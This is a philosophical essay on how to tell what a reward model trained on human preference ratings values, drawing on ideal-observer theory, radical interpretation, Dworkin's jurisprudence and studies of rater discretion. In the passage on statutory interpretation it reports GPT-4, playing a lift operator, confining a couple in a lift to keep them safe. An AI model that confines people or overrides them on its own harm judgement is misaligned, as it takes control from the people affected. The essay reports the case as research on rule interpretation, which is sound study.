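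The commenter's suggestion works well for ratings. Suppose raters who read the policy before the replies prefer a curt reply, while those who read it afterwards prefer a full explanation. If both groups prefer either reply to one with the wrong deadline, then the model values the correct deadline, and there is no fact about whether it values curtness over explanation. The more kinds of conditions the company counts as ideal, the fewer comparisons will come out the same under all of them.

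A change in the rater's own values would be more serious. Murphy (1999) summarises Rosati's objection that the desires of our hypothetical selves would lack authority over us. Christiano had a related worry about approval-directed agents. If he thought about a question for a very long time, he might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He preferred to ask what he would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, and to extend the overseer's powers in small steps that the earlier overseer could approve of.

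His caution makes sense for the support company, because ten minutes with the returns policy will not change what a rater cares about. But a few hours may be too short for a rater who has to judge a large computer program, and the extra time or tools that would make her judgement reliable could also change what she cares about. Loeb's two intuitions then start to conflict, because each addition improves the information behind the preference but may weaken its connection with anything that motivates the actual rater.

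Sobel thinks philosophers exaggerate this danger. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and they don't find it alienating that the answer reflects knowledge they lack. A parent who tells a child to try a food because she might like it is still appealing to the child's own tastes. This argument is persuasive where the actual person would welcome the correction once she had it, but the raters who enjoyed the joke might not welcome training that made them stop enjoying it.

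Sometimes the ideal conditions change a person's situation but not her values. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named the mistake of ignoring this and found it in some versions of the ideal-observer theory, among other places. Kate Manne had proposed that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had talked it over with her. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, gives a counterexample. Ms. Introvert is lonely after a long time without speaking to anyone, and an old friend is in town, so she has an excellent reason to call. But any conversation exhausts her for weeks, so after talking to the adviser she would have no desire to call. The test wrongly implies that she has no reason to call, because talking to the adviser removes the loneliness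 that gave her one.

Manne has a reply to simpler cases, such as that of a man who wants gin and is about to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains petrol. He has a reason to find out what is in the glass, but after a full conversation with the adviser he would already know, and so would have no wish to find out. Manne suggests considering a shorter conversation, in which the adviser says only that the glass does not contain what he thinks. Hyun accepts this reply for the man with the glass, but it doesn't help with Ms. Introvert, since even the shortest conversation exhausts her.

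Ratings can go wrong in the same way. A rater in a hurry can easily notice that a long reply would annoy a hurried customer. If the company gives her ten quiet minutes and a copy of the policy, she may find the long reply interesting. A fully informed rater also already knows the deadline, so she may see no point in a reply that advises the customer to check it with the shop.

The usual remedy is to treat the idealised person as an adviser. Railton's formula is based on what the informed person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* describes Sobel's reason for a similar rule: the actual person has some reasons only because she is not ideal, and a theory based on the ideal person's own reasons would miss them. The company can do the same by asking its informed and unhurried raters which reply they would want a hurried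 and uninformed customer to receive. Manne's theory also used an adviser, but it depended on how the person would feel after meeting her. To avoid Hyun's objection, the adviser must give her verdict without meeting the person.

### The circle in "reasonable"

In his ideal-observer theory of 1952, Roderick Firth tried to describe an ideal judge without using moral terms. According to a summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, Firth's observer knows all the nonmoral facts, perceives everything vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Because the observer's knowledge covers only nonmoral facts, Firth can describe the observer without first saying what is right.

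Firth's observer is roughly an informed and coherent rater with no personal stake. She might laugh at the joke about the customer's spelling, and Firth would then have to accept her verdict. A critic who objects that an ideal observer would not laugh is using a prior opinion about the joke to choose the observer. The reasonable rater raises the same problem more directly. If "reasonable" means responding correctly to reasons, we must already know which responses are correct before we can say what she would choose, yet her choices were supposed to determine what is correct.

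Smith describes how this problem defeated his own theory. In *The Moral Problem* he had argued that fully rational people would converge on the same basic desires as their arguments improved. He now imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully consider each other's arguments. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone, while Shcanlon concludes that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another. To decide whether either is an ideal reasoner, Smith needs to say which of them started from credible premises. He cannot define credible premises as those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because he was using the ideal reasoner to explain what is desirable. In the book he had tried to exclude people guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he says he never showed how to identify these faults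 without assuming the answer.

Two raters at the support company could be in the same position. One gives most weight to how quickly a reply solves the problem, and the other will not accept any reply that embarrasses the customer. Both know the facts, are consistent, and have listened to each other, so anyone who called one of them unreasonable would be taking a side.

Smith now hopes to escape the circle by starting from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing have a standard built in. A parasite, for example, is a better parasite the more successfully it feeds off its host, and we can see that without moral assumptions. Agents form beliefs and act to satisfy their desires, and Smith argues that an account of what makes an agent ideal leads to moral requirements that apply to all agents able to reflect. A similar argument might work for some ratings. Perhaps judging answers to factual questions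 partly consists in noticing when they are false, in which case a good judge of such answers would catch the wrong deadline. But it is much harder to derive from the nature of judging, or even of agency, how much a customer's embarrassment should count.

A more modest response is to accept that nobody can define "reasonable" without using values and to teach the term through examples, as courts do. Even when judges offer a formula, they rely on values to apply it. In 1947 Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

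B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it costs the company 20 cents to check a reply against the policy, and an unchecked reply has a 2 per cent chance of costing the customer 60 dollars. Then P × L is 1.20 dollars, and the company ought to check. But this calculation counts a dollar lost by the customer as equal to a dollar spent by the company. If the customer's dollar counted for a tenth as much, the expected loss would come to 12 cents, and a reasonable company would not bother.

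I think of this as no defect in a legal standard, which a jury can apply well without defining it.

The idealised-rater view faces a problem if a reasonable rater's choices depend on prior judgements about reasons, because the rater then cannot be what makes those judgements correct. Someone who accepts this might as well drop the rater and appeal to the reasons directly.

### What the past ratings are still for

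If a hypothetical rater's judgement fixes the values, the company's actual ratings no longer fix anything by themselves. A list of the raters' names would identify whose idealised judgement counts just as well as the ratings would. Anything else the ratings contribute depends on how the company idealises the raters.

If the idealised raters are the original raters with more knowledge, the existing ratings are evidence of what they would choose. Some of this evidence is very good. A rater who compares two correct replies that differ only in tone may already know everything relevant, in which case her choice is already an informed one. When raters lacked a relevant fact, their ratings can be worthless as evidence, however many there are.

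The shoe example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the company gives even odds to two explanations of its raters' choices: they value accuracy but misjudge it, or they care more about fluency. The ratings it already has cannot shift those odds, because the raters didn't know the policy. The company then tells a rater the policy, and she picks the clumsy, correct reply. That choice has a probability of 0.731 if the raters value accuracy and 0.269 if they care more about fluency, so it raises the odds that they value accuracy to about 2.7 to 1. Three such choices raise them to about 20 to 1.

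If the idealised rater is the actual rater made coherent, the past ratings are also what gets revised. Two groups who started with different preferences could each remove every contradiction and still disagree, only because they started with different preferences. So the actual ratings still influence the values, although any one of them could be revised.

Actual ratings matter much less if the idealised rater is a reasonable one. If the reasons show that a joke at the customer's expense makes a reply worse, no number of favourable ratings can make it better, and a company that already understood those reasons would not need ratings to settle the question. Ratings could still decide matters of taste, such as which of two equally polite greetings to use. They could also serve as testimony. If nine in ten well-informed people dislike a reply, there is probably something wrong with it, even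 if nobody can yet say what.

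## The view that values must be read through reasons

The support company could ask which values make the best sense of its actual raters' choices, instead of replacing those raters with an idealised one who is better placed to judge. On this view the ratings matter a great deal, but they need interpreting, and the correct interpretation is the one on which the raters had the best reasons for choosing as they did.

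### Radical interpretation

The philosopher Donald Davidson named the project of radical interpretation in 1973, and David Lewis restated it a year later. Lewis imagined getting to know a man called Karl, starting with no information about what Karl believes, wants or means. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Lewis's statement of the task: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." Davidson's interpreter may use only facts about behaviour, whereas Lewis's may use any physical fact, including facts about Karl's brain.

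Suppose an interpreter tries this on one of the company's raters. The interpreter first records which two replies were on her screen, what her instructions said, whether she opened the returns policy and which reply she picked. The interpreter then proposes a full set of beliefs and desires for her, each with a strength. One proposal might be that she is fairly sure the fluent reply is correct and wants the customer to have the right deadline. The interpreter checks whether her evidence supported those beliefs, and whether someone with those beliefs and desires would have picked that reply. After trying other proposals in the same way and testing each one against all her other choices, the interpreter accepts the one that does best overall.

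Philosophers call the requirement to interpret a person favorably "charity", and they disagree about what counts as favorable. J. R. G. Williams, a philosopher who has developed Lewis's approach, explained the difference in an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions. Davidson thought that an interpreter should interpret people as believing what is true and loving what is good. On Williams's reading, Lewis asked only that people be interpreted as responding rationally to their evidence and acting rationally on their beliefs and desires. By that standard, attributing a true belief to someone whose evidence doesn't support it doesn't improve an interpretation.

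Lewis's version helps with the question about returning shoes, where the raters' choices fit two explanations. The raters may have cared about accuracy but misjudged it, or they may have judged both replies correctly but cared more about fluency. The second explanation requires them to have known about a 14-day deadline they had never seen, so their evidence counts against it.

It is harder to rule out that the raters had no opinion about the deadline and simply liked good prose. People who have not read the policy could reasonably have no opinion about it, and anyone who likes good prose would naturally pick the fluent reply. So the interpreter still has to decide whether the raters cared about accuracy or style.

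### Why coherence is not enough

This kind of rationality helps an interpreter reject some of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations of behaviour, but not all of them. It rules out the explanation that raters want inaccuracy and always fail to get it, because rational people don't reliably defeat their own aims. It also counts against the explanation that raters value nothing, since they would then have no reason to favour one sort of reply consistently. But it doesn't count against the explanation that a rater values only making exactly the choices she makes, because every choice would then serve her desires perfectly.

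Williams has a similar example about beliefs. On one strange interpretation, a woman called Sally thinks the universe is empty outside her "bubble", the surroundings she can perceive and affect. All her evidence comes from inside the bubble, and her actions have their effects there, so this interpretation can fit both her evidence and her behaviour.

In *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams defends the solution from his book *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). It depends on a distinction between structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's beliefs, desires and actions fit together, and substantive rationality, which also requires her to respond to good reasons. Sally could be structurally rational while believing in the bubble, but she has no good reason to think that the world ends at the limit of her reach. Williams holds that the correct interpretation of a person is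 the one that makes her most substantively rational, given her evidence and how she is disposed to act.

The same principle counts against interpretations that swap the things a person is thinking about. An interpreter could claim that Sally's concept of red stands for some bizarre property, and reinterpret her other concepts so that each of her thoughts is still true in the same circumstances. Williams objects that bizarre properties have no place in genuine explanations. If Sally were thinking about them, her explanations of what she sees would be much worse than if she were thinking about red. Like Lewis, he therefore prefers natural properties to contrived ones, but he derives the preference from what it takes to reason well.

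A person can respond to good reasons and still be wrong. The philosopher Imogen Dickie challenged Williams with a case in which a demon knocks balls about on a whim. Sally happens to see red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. Williams replied that her belief is false but justified, because she reasoned well from misleading data. Similarly, if nearly every fluent reply a rater has seen was accurate, she can reasonably expect the next one to be accurate, and an interpreter can treat her choice of the 30-day reply as an honest mistake.

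### Interpreting the raters

Williams does not discuss reward models, but his principle applies to raters with little change, because they are people with evidence and reasons. The company's first three ratings fit many scores, including accuracy, length, and a version of accuracy that reverses on topics no rater has seen. Nobody has a good reason to want customers well informed about refunds and misinformed about cancellations, so the interpreter can reject the reversing score without measuring its complexity. Length is a more serious candidate, since a longer reply may be more complete. But someone whose job is to compare answers to customers' questions has much better reason to care whether an answer is true than how long it is. On the most reasonable interpretation, the raters valued accuracy, and the accurate replies happened to be long.

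The case of the shoes is less clear. If the raters cared only about accuracy, they must have treated fluency as a very strong sign of it, which is a poor inference unless experience had taught them to trust fluent writing. This interpretation attributes better values to the raters but worse judgment of evidence, and Williams's principle doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

An interpreter also needs an account of which reasons bear on a rating. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out the "thick" content of human values. Philosophers call concepts such as courtesy and evasiveness thick because they describe and evaluate at once. A rating records that a rater preferred one reply to another, but not that the other was evasive, and the next evasive reply may share no other feature with it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that expected utility theory, the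 standard theory of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Williams uses substantive rationality to fill a very similar gap.

They propose aligning AI systems with standards that the people concerned would negotiate to suit each system's social role. An interpreter could use these standards to help identify the relevant reasons. Most people would agree that a support agent should be accurate and patient, but someone comparing two short stories would need different standards.

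Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all. An interpreter could then be sure the raters valued both accuracy and courtesy, but have no grounds for claiming that a unit of accuracy was worth 2.3 units of courtesy. A reward model must contain some such number, so part of its score will go beyond what the interpretation supports.

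### Interpreting the reward model

The company could extend this method to its reward model by interpreting the network itself. Or it could interpret only the raters, and treat the model as meant to continue what they were doing.

These approaches give different results for the three networks that fit the company's first ratings equally well. One of them had a weight of 0.2 on accuracy and 0.8 on length. It receives a measure of accuracy as an input and gives it little weight, so an interpreter who looks only at the network can hardly conclude that it values accuracy but was misled. An interpreter who starts from the raters will conclude that all three networks are supposed to value accuracy, and that this one does so least well.

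Interpreting the network directly is awkward because the method was designed for agents who act on evidence. A rater chooses between replies to achieve something, if only to finish the task well, whereas an ordinary reward model returns a number. Chalmers offers one solution, which is to attribute "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. In his example, a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees even if it has no desires.

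Williams's reason for caring about rationality is harder to extend to a reward model. In the interview, he connected rationality with the purpose of attributing beliefs and desires to people. If someone is rational, we can offer her reasons and trust her to respond to them properly. The company can show a rater the returns policy and ask her to reconsider. It can also add the policy to the reward model's input, and the score may well change, but the interpreter would still have to find out whether that change amounts to responding to a reason.

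Williams wants his theory to apply beyond humans, and mentions octopuses, aliens and future general AI as possible thinkers. But he requires more than the right behaviour. He denies that a creature running on an enormous lookup table would share Sally's beliefs and desires, even if it behaved as she does. By that standard, a file listing all of a reward model's scores would not share the model's values, if the model has any.

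There is also a practical reason to interpret raters charitably but not networks. Engineers test a network to find its faults, and an interpreter who makes its scores look as reasonable as possible will tend to hide them. Interpreting the raters avoids this problem, but it requires the premise that the model's job is to carry on their values. The company's purpose in building the model could justify that premise, and perhaps the model's training history could too.

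### Fit and justification

Judges face a similar problem when they work out what a series of past decisions commits them to. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave two tests for this in *Law's Empire* (1986). As Caputo describes them in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), the judge begins with several principles that might explain the earlier decisions and drops those that fail to match most of the important decisions. This test of fit sets only a rough threshold. The judge then chooses the remaining principle that best justifies the legal record, meaning the one that shows it in the best moral light.

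To pass the first stage, a candidate must also state a genuine principle. Dworkin's main example is a mother who suffered nervous shock after a road accident injured her family, though she had not been at the scene. One candidate would compensate people for shock suffered at the scene but not for shock suffered later. Dworkin rejects it because it does not connect this distinction to any wider moral consideration. A score that reverses on topics no rater has seen fails for the same reason.

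Caputo doesn't apply the tests to ratings, but the support company could. Suppose it now has ratings of 32 pairs of replies. In 24 pairs, one reply was both more accurate and longer, and raters chose it every time. In the other eight, the more accurate reply was shorter, and raters chose it three times. The company sets its threshold for fit at three-quarters of the ratings.

| Candidate principle | Ratings it fits | Passes on fit? | Justification |
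|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the shorter reply | 3 of 32 (9%) | No | Some: it saves the customer time |
| Prefer the longer reply | 29 of 32 (91%) | Yes | Weak: extra words help only if they are useful |
| Prefer the more accurate reply | 27 of 32 (84%) | Yes | Strong: customers act on what they read |
| Prefer accuracy on topics in the ratings and inaccuracy on others | 27 of 32 (84%) | No, because it states no principle | None |

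On this view, accuracy is the better interpretation of the ratings because it has a better justification than length, even though length fits two more of them. The five times raters chose a longer, less accurate reply count as mistakes. An ordinary reward model trained on the same ratings would tend to favour length. When accuracy and length conflicted, raters chose the accurate reply three times out of eight, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a score about half a point below the longer reply's.

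The ratings can still rule out a well-justified principle. If the company collected 20 more pairs in which accuracy and length conflicted, and raters chose the longer reply every time, accuracy would fit only 27 of 52 ratings and would be ruled out. Those 20 choices would make no difference on the view that a reasonable rater's preferences determine the values.

The result depends heavily on the threshold, however. An interpreter who required 90 per cent would reject accuracy at the start and keep length. Dworkin gives no figure, and according to Caputo, he concedes that each judge will rely on a fairly individual conception of the law and apply it partly by feel.

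### Principles and cases

Caputo himself compares Dworkin's tests to two stages in building a language model. He matches fit to pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from a large body of text. He matches justification to Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model judges and revises responses using written principles. But he notes that pretraining keeps whatever patterns it finds, while Dworkin's judge rejects those that express no principle. Reward-model training likewise keeps a preference for longer responses as long as length predicts the raters' choices.

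The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that judges need very general principles. He thinks they reason mainly by analogy with earlier cases, and that people who disagree about principles can often agree about a particular outcome. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, two raters may prefer the 14-day reply, one because misleading people is wrong and the other because wrong deadlines lead to complaints. The company can use both ratings without deciding whose reason is better.

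Caputo compares Sunstein's account with case-based reasoning, an approach to alignment from the University of Washington. Researchers there took legal questions from an online forum and existing case studies, and asked experts which details would change the best response. A language model then wrote variations on the cases, for instance by changing a person's age, and members of the public judged possible responses. When Caputo wrote, the researchers had not yet used the cases to train a language model.

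A judge needs a standard of relevant similarity to reason by analogy, because any two cases are alike in countless ways. Sunstein accepts that analogy itself cannot provide this standard. The two raters who agreed about the shoes may disagree when a false answer would please the customer and nobody would complain. Caputo concludes that both principles and cases are necessary, since cases give content to a vague principle and a principle shows which features of the cases matter. Under Sunstein's approach, ratings therefore still need interpretation to determine a reward model's values, though the interpretation is less ambitious.

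### Whose reasons count

One danger is that interpreters will find their own values in the ratings. Sunstein gives the legal example of *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation by appealing to the public welfare and citing earlier cases. Sunstein thinks Holmes was wrong to start from a very general principle without considering narrower ones that could also explain those cases. A manager who was sure that customers like a firm tone could misuse the company's ratings in the same way.

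On Williams's theory, whether an interpretation is correct depends on which reasons really are good, not on the interpreter's opinion of what is reasonable, which can be wrong. This is a good answer to the objection that the theory makes the raters' values depend on who interprets them, but it is much less useful to a company with two sincere interpreters who disagree.

Williams also considers a deeper version of the worry, that our talk of beliefs and desires might contain an arbitrary choice. He imagines a community that reports lengths as bare numbers, without mentioning that the numbers depend on a standard metre, and a neighbouring community that does the same with feet. Neither has made a mistake, but each has mixed an arbitrary choice of unit into its reports. Williams thinks charity is not arbitrary in this way, because we attribute beliefs and desires partly to find people we can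 reason with.

That seems a reasonable defence of looking for good reasons in people's behaviour, but it doesn't show that everyone who wants to reason with a rater must give courtesy the same weight. Who has the right to decide how much weight it gets in a reward model is a separate political question.

### Raters with bad reasons

Reading raters charitably might also make bad raters look better than they are. It is more plausible that the raters who chose the joke about a customer's spelling like this kind of joke and don't much mind whom it hurts than that they cared about her and thought it would cheer her up. Nothing they had seen suggested that someone struggling with English would enjoy the joke. To make their values look better, an interpreter has to attribute a foolish belief to them, and do so again for every similar pair.

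The most reasonable interpretation of a group of people can therefore be unflattering. If the reward model learned to score such jokes highly, its scores would accurately reflect the raters' values, and the company should object to those values rather than call the scores a model error.

A charitable interpretation is more tempting when it attributes only a small mistake to the raters. Suppose raters prefer replies that tell customers with foreign names to send extra identification. They may be prejudiced, or they may have misread an ambiguous line in the guidelines. If the line really is ambiguous, an interpreter can easily attribute the preference to a misreading, even though prejudice may be the real cause.

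Williams's theory has some protection against this because it covers what people are disposed to do as well as what they have done. If the raters would make the same choices under corrected guidelines, the excuse fails, even if the company never corrects them. But the company usually has only the ratings. Dickie objected more generally that something can stop a person from responding to reasons without changing what her thoughts are about. Prejudice could likewise stop raters from responding to reasons while leaving them with definite values. Williams replies only to the case of the demon and acknowledges that this does not fully answer Dickie's challenge.

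### Whether there is one correct interpretation

Chalmers wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a method that would list a system's attitudes as they occur. A simple log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers points out that Lewis's project is more practical for AI systems than for Karl, because researchers can know almost everything about a network's computations.

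If such a log listed accuracy among a reward model's goals, it would seem to show directly what the model values. But in early 2025, Chalmers thought existing methods revealed much less about goals than about beliefs. For example, it was not obvious how to extend probes to goals.

Sparse auto-encoders, which break a network's activity down into a very large number of features, have a different limitation. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is sycophantic, but Chalmers notes that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever a reward model favours a long reply may reflect a tendency in the model without representing length as good.

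*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises an older difficulty about Chalmers's proposal. If the correct attitudes are those that best rationalise a system's behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit equally well. A thought log would then depend partly on the interpreter's earlier choices. The abstract concludes that researchers must either reject this approach to content or defend constraints strict enough to leave only one set.

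Chalmers had already conceded that theories based on how a system uses its internal states often leave much undetermined. He notes that philosophers increasingly combine them with theories based on the information those states carry. Combining them helps little with the support company's original model, because accuracy and length increased together in every comparison it was trained on.

Substantive rationality is a stricter constraint, but it may not leave a single interpretation either. Suppose the principle that a reply should leave the customer able to act fits the company's 32 ratings as well as accuracy does. The two principles favor the same reply in most cases, but not when one reply gives the exact deadline with no instructions and the other gives clear instructions with an approximate deadline. If the reasons for each principle are equally good, there may be no fact about which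 one the raters valued.

In the interview, Williams recalled concluding in his early work that we cannot live with indeterminacy, because content could not then do what we need it to do. This is convincing for the bubble, where the rival interpretations differ on whether most of the universe exists, but less so for two principles that differ on a few replies to customers. The company could train its model on the pairs where both principles give the same result and ask the raters about the others, accepting that the raters' answers might partly create the preference.

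### When interpreters disagree

Even if there is a single correct interpretation, people may not agree on what it is. Having an AI system do the interpreting may not solve this problem for the company. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) think that AI systems cannot yet do the moral reasoning Dworkin's approach requires, although they expect this to improve. Some evidence also suggests that AI systems disagree with one another about what rules mean.

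*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) begins with a case in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Told that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, it shut a couple in the lift to keep them safe. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there might do more harm than good. The rules had not changed, and both decisions were attempts to prevent harm.

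To measure disagreement systematically, the researchers then adapted 56 rules from the published constitution for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, into requirements, for example that a response must "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open language models judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, one about equality and fair treatment and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, the figure was more than 85 per cent.

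The figure for the 20 rules is less dramatic than it sounds, because a single differing judgement among the five models counts as disagreement. If each model independently departed from the usual interpretation 13 per cent of the time, about half of the conversations would show disagreement (1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50). To reach 85 per cent, each model would have to do so nearly a third of the time, which is a high rate for judging whether a response follows a rule.

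For the five most disputed rules, He and colleagues tested whether instructions about how to interpret a rule would help. They used 5,000 conversations and 12 strategies adapted from legal practice. One strategy told the models to interpret a rule narrowly, as judges do when they keep closely to the text, and another to interpret it broadly, in light of its purpose. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy,

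H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of models that give each answer. With a yes-or-no question and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if all five models agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

For all five rules, average entropy was highest or close to highest when the models had no strategy. How much a strategy helped varied by rule. Many strategies reduced disagreement about whether a response made unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it for the rule about humanity's benefit.

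Changing the strategy can also reverse a model's judgement about whether a response follows a rule, according to *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a short account of the same research. With no instructions, all five models tended to interpret rules broadly, though most interpreted a few rules narrowly.

The interpreters in this study were language models reading written rules, so the results are only indirect evidence about people interpreting ratings. People might agree more often because they share a background, or less often because a set of ratings has no wording to limit how they interpret it. The study also measured whether the models agreed, not whether they were right. The support company could easily get its interpreters to agree by telling them all to require a fit of 90 per cent, but they would then all conclude that its raters valued length.

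## The view that someone has to decide, or that there is nothing to find

There may be no right answer about what the support company's raters valued, though interpreters who disagree about it usually assume that one of them could be right. The ratings may not determine an answer until somebody decides what they are for, or they may have a meaning only within a practice in which people correct one another. Some engineers would go further and say the question is pointless, because a network does the same thing whatever anyone says it values.

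### What raters are for

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement by answering as they think the designers would if the designers had time for every case. They may supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a deadline is right, or about what some community believes or prefers. Or they may exercise authority, so that their verdict gives the company a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not the verdict is correct.

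Coyne agrees that a single rater comparing replies on a screen has no authority. He thinks a group of raters could have it, as a "mini-legislature", if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions. The developer would still write the questions and decide how to count the answers, much as a government sets up an independent agency and then leaves it alone.

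Coyne wants to help developers design their training, and he doesn't offer a theory of what makes it true that a reward model values something. But his roles suggest one, because the same ratings support different values under different roles, and somebody has to assign the role. In the shoe example, for instance, 73 of 100 raters who had not read the policy chose the fluent reply with the wrong deadline.

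| Role of the raters | What would make those 73 ratings mistaken | What settles a new case |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | The designers would have chosen the other reply | The designers' opinion |
| Give evidence of a fact | The policy says 14 days | The policy |
| Give evidence of public preferences | Most of the public would choose the other reply | What the public prefers, as a better sample would show |
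| Exercise authority | Only a verdict outside the limits of their authority | A vote of the raters or of a new panel |

If the raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, the designers have no reason to keep a rating they disagree with. If the raters supply evidence, ignoring them would be irrational, but the written policy can easily outweigh 73 people who have not seen it. If the raters have authority, overruling them means taking back a decision the company had handed over. Even a panel with authority to rule on what is harmful, Coyne says, must at least express a reasonable view of harmfulness.

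The role also affects the scores. A company that wants to know what the public prefers should train on the share of raters who chose each reply, and a share of 73 per cent produces a gap of about one point between the two replies' scores. If the company instead wants to extend its designers' judgement, Coyne thinks a majority verdict is often enough, since the company can treat disagreement as noise. The fluent reply then counts as the winner, and training keeps widening the gap until the company stops.

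On questions of fact, a majority of raters can be more reliable than a single rater. If five raters each have an independent 60 per cent chance of picking the correct reply, the majority will be right 68 per cent of the time. But if each has a 27 per cent chance, like the raters who had not read the policy, the majority will be right only 13 per cent of the time.

Coyne finds all three roles in published work. InstructGPT's researchers said they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping for the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne classes this use of ratings as evidence. His example of authority is jury learning, a method that lets a developer choose which groups of raters decide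 and in what proportions.

Some combinations are self-defeating. For example, a company cannot treat raters as representatives of the public and also dismiss those who disagree with its staff. Evidence and authority are more compatible. A jury's verdict may deserve respect both because juries tend to be right and because their members were chosen at random. Extension and evidence normally conflict, but if the designers only want the correct deadline, raters who look for it serve both purposes.

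Raters may not know which role they have. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a request for company policy, community standards or a personal opinion. The ratings may therefore mix answers to different questions.

### How much a decision settles

Coyne thinks the role developers should give raters depends on the question. Raters should supply evidence about whether a dose of medicine is correct, because that is a matter of fact. Whether a word is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so raters should supply evidence of that. The company can largely decide for itself whether a chatbot's tone is excited or neutral. More surprisingly, Coyne recommends giving raters authority over whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. There is a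 fact about who won, but he thinks the choice to refuse raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

He therefore recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities. The support company could have informed raters judge accuracy and its own staff judge tone. It would still need to decide how much each counts in the final score. Coyne replies that this too is a question for extension, evidence or authority. That is reasonable, but someone then has to choose a role for the raters who will set the weights. To avoid an endless series of such choices, the company must at some point make one that no earlier choice of role authorises.

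A decision also explains less about what the model values than it seems to. If raters extend the designers' judgement, that judgement must be definite enough to extend. But the designers have considered only finitely many cases, so Kripke's sceptic could ask them, too, which rule they had in mind. If they answer that they will decide each new case when it comes up, then the model could not have been right or wrong about that case beforehand.

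A decision doesn't change the network either. If the company announced that its raters had been giving evidence of accuracy all along, the fluent reply would still score one point higher, and a chatbot trained on the scores would turn out the same. But the decision would change whether the company should treat that one-point lead as a fault.

Companies may also announce one role for raters and give them another. Coyne worries about developers who say they deferred to experts or the public when they kept control themselves, so that someone else seems responsible for harm. If announcing a role were enough to settle it, the announcement couldn't be wrong. The role must therefore depend at least partly on how the company selects, checks and overrules raters.

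### Measuring the raters' discretion

Raters usually make many decisions that nobody explicitly assigned to them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare this freedom to the discretion of judges and propose ways to measure it. They start with a list of principles and ask which of two replies each principle favours. There is consensus if at least one principle favours a reply and none favours the other, conflict if two favour different replies, and indifference if none favours either.

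If the support company's principles were accuracy and brevity, they would conflict when a rater compared a long correct reply with a short wrong one. Two replies that differed only in their greeting would be equally good by both principles, so neither principle could explain why a rater chose one over the other.

Buyl and colleagues applied this method to two public sets of human ratings, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project and had the language model GPT-4o judge which reply each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, and there was consensus or indifference in the rest.

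Buyl and colleagues measure "arbitrariness" by how often a rater goes against the consensus of 21 principles. For overall preferences, the figure was 28.9 per cent in the Anthropic data and 14.4 per cent in the Peking data. "Arbitrary" is a harsh word for this, because some raters may have had good reasons that the list leaves out. Neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind it, and the raters were not working from these 21. The consensus was also based on GPT-4o's opinion of what the principles implied, so GPT-4o went against it less than 1 per cent of the time. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their judge.

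When principles conflict, the raters' choices reveal which ones they put first. Buyl and colleagues give each principle a weight w and fit the weights so that

P(rater sides with principle 1 over principle 2) = σ(w₁ − w₂).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to principles instead of replies, so a principle one point above another should win about 73 per cent of their conflicts. In the Anthropic data, no principle won every conflict, but rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism ranked near the top, while helpfulness and obedience ranked near the bottom.

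They then compared rankings by counting the pairs of principles that two judges put in opposite orders. Twenty-one principles form 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 14.3 per cent means about 30 pairs are reversed. The table gives the discrepancy between the human raters and several models.

| Model | Anthropic data | Peking data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built from Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
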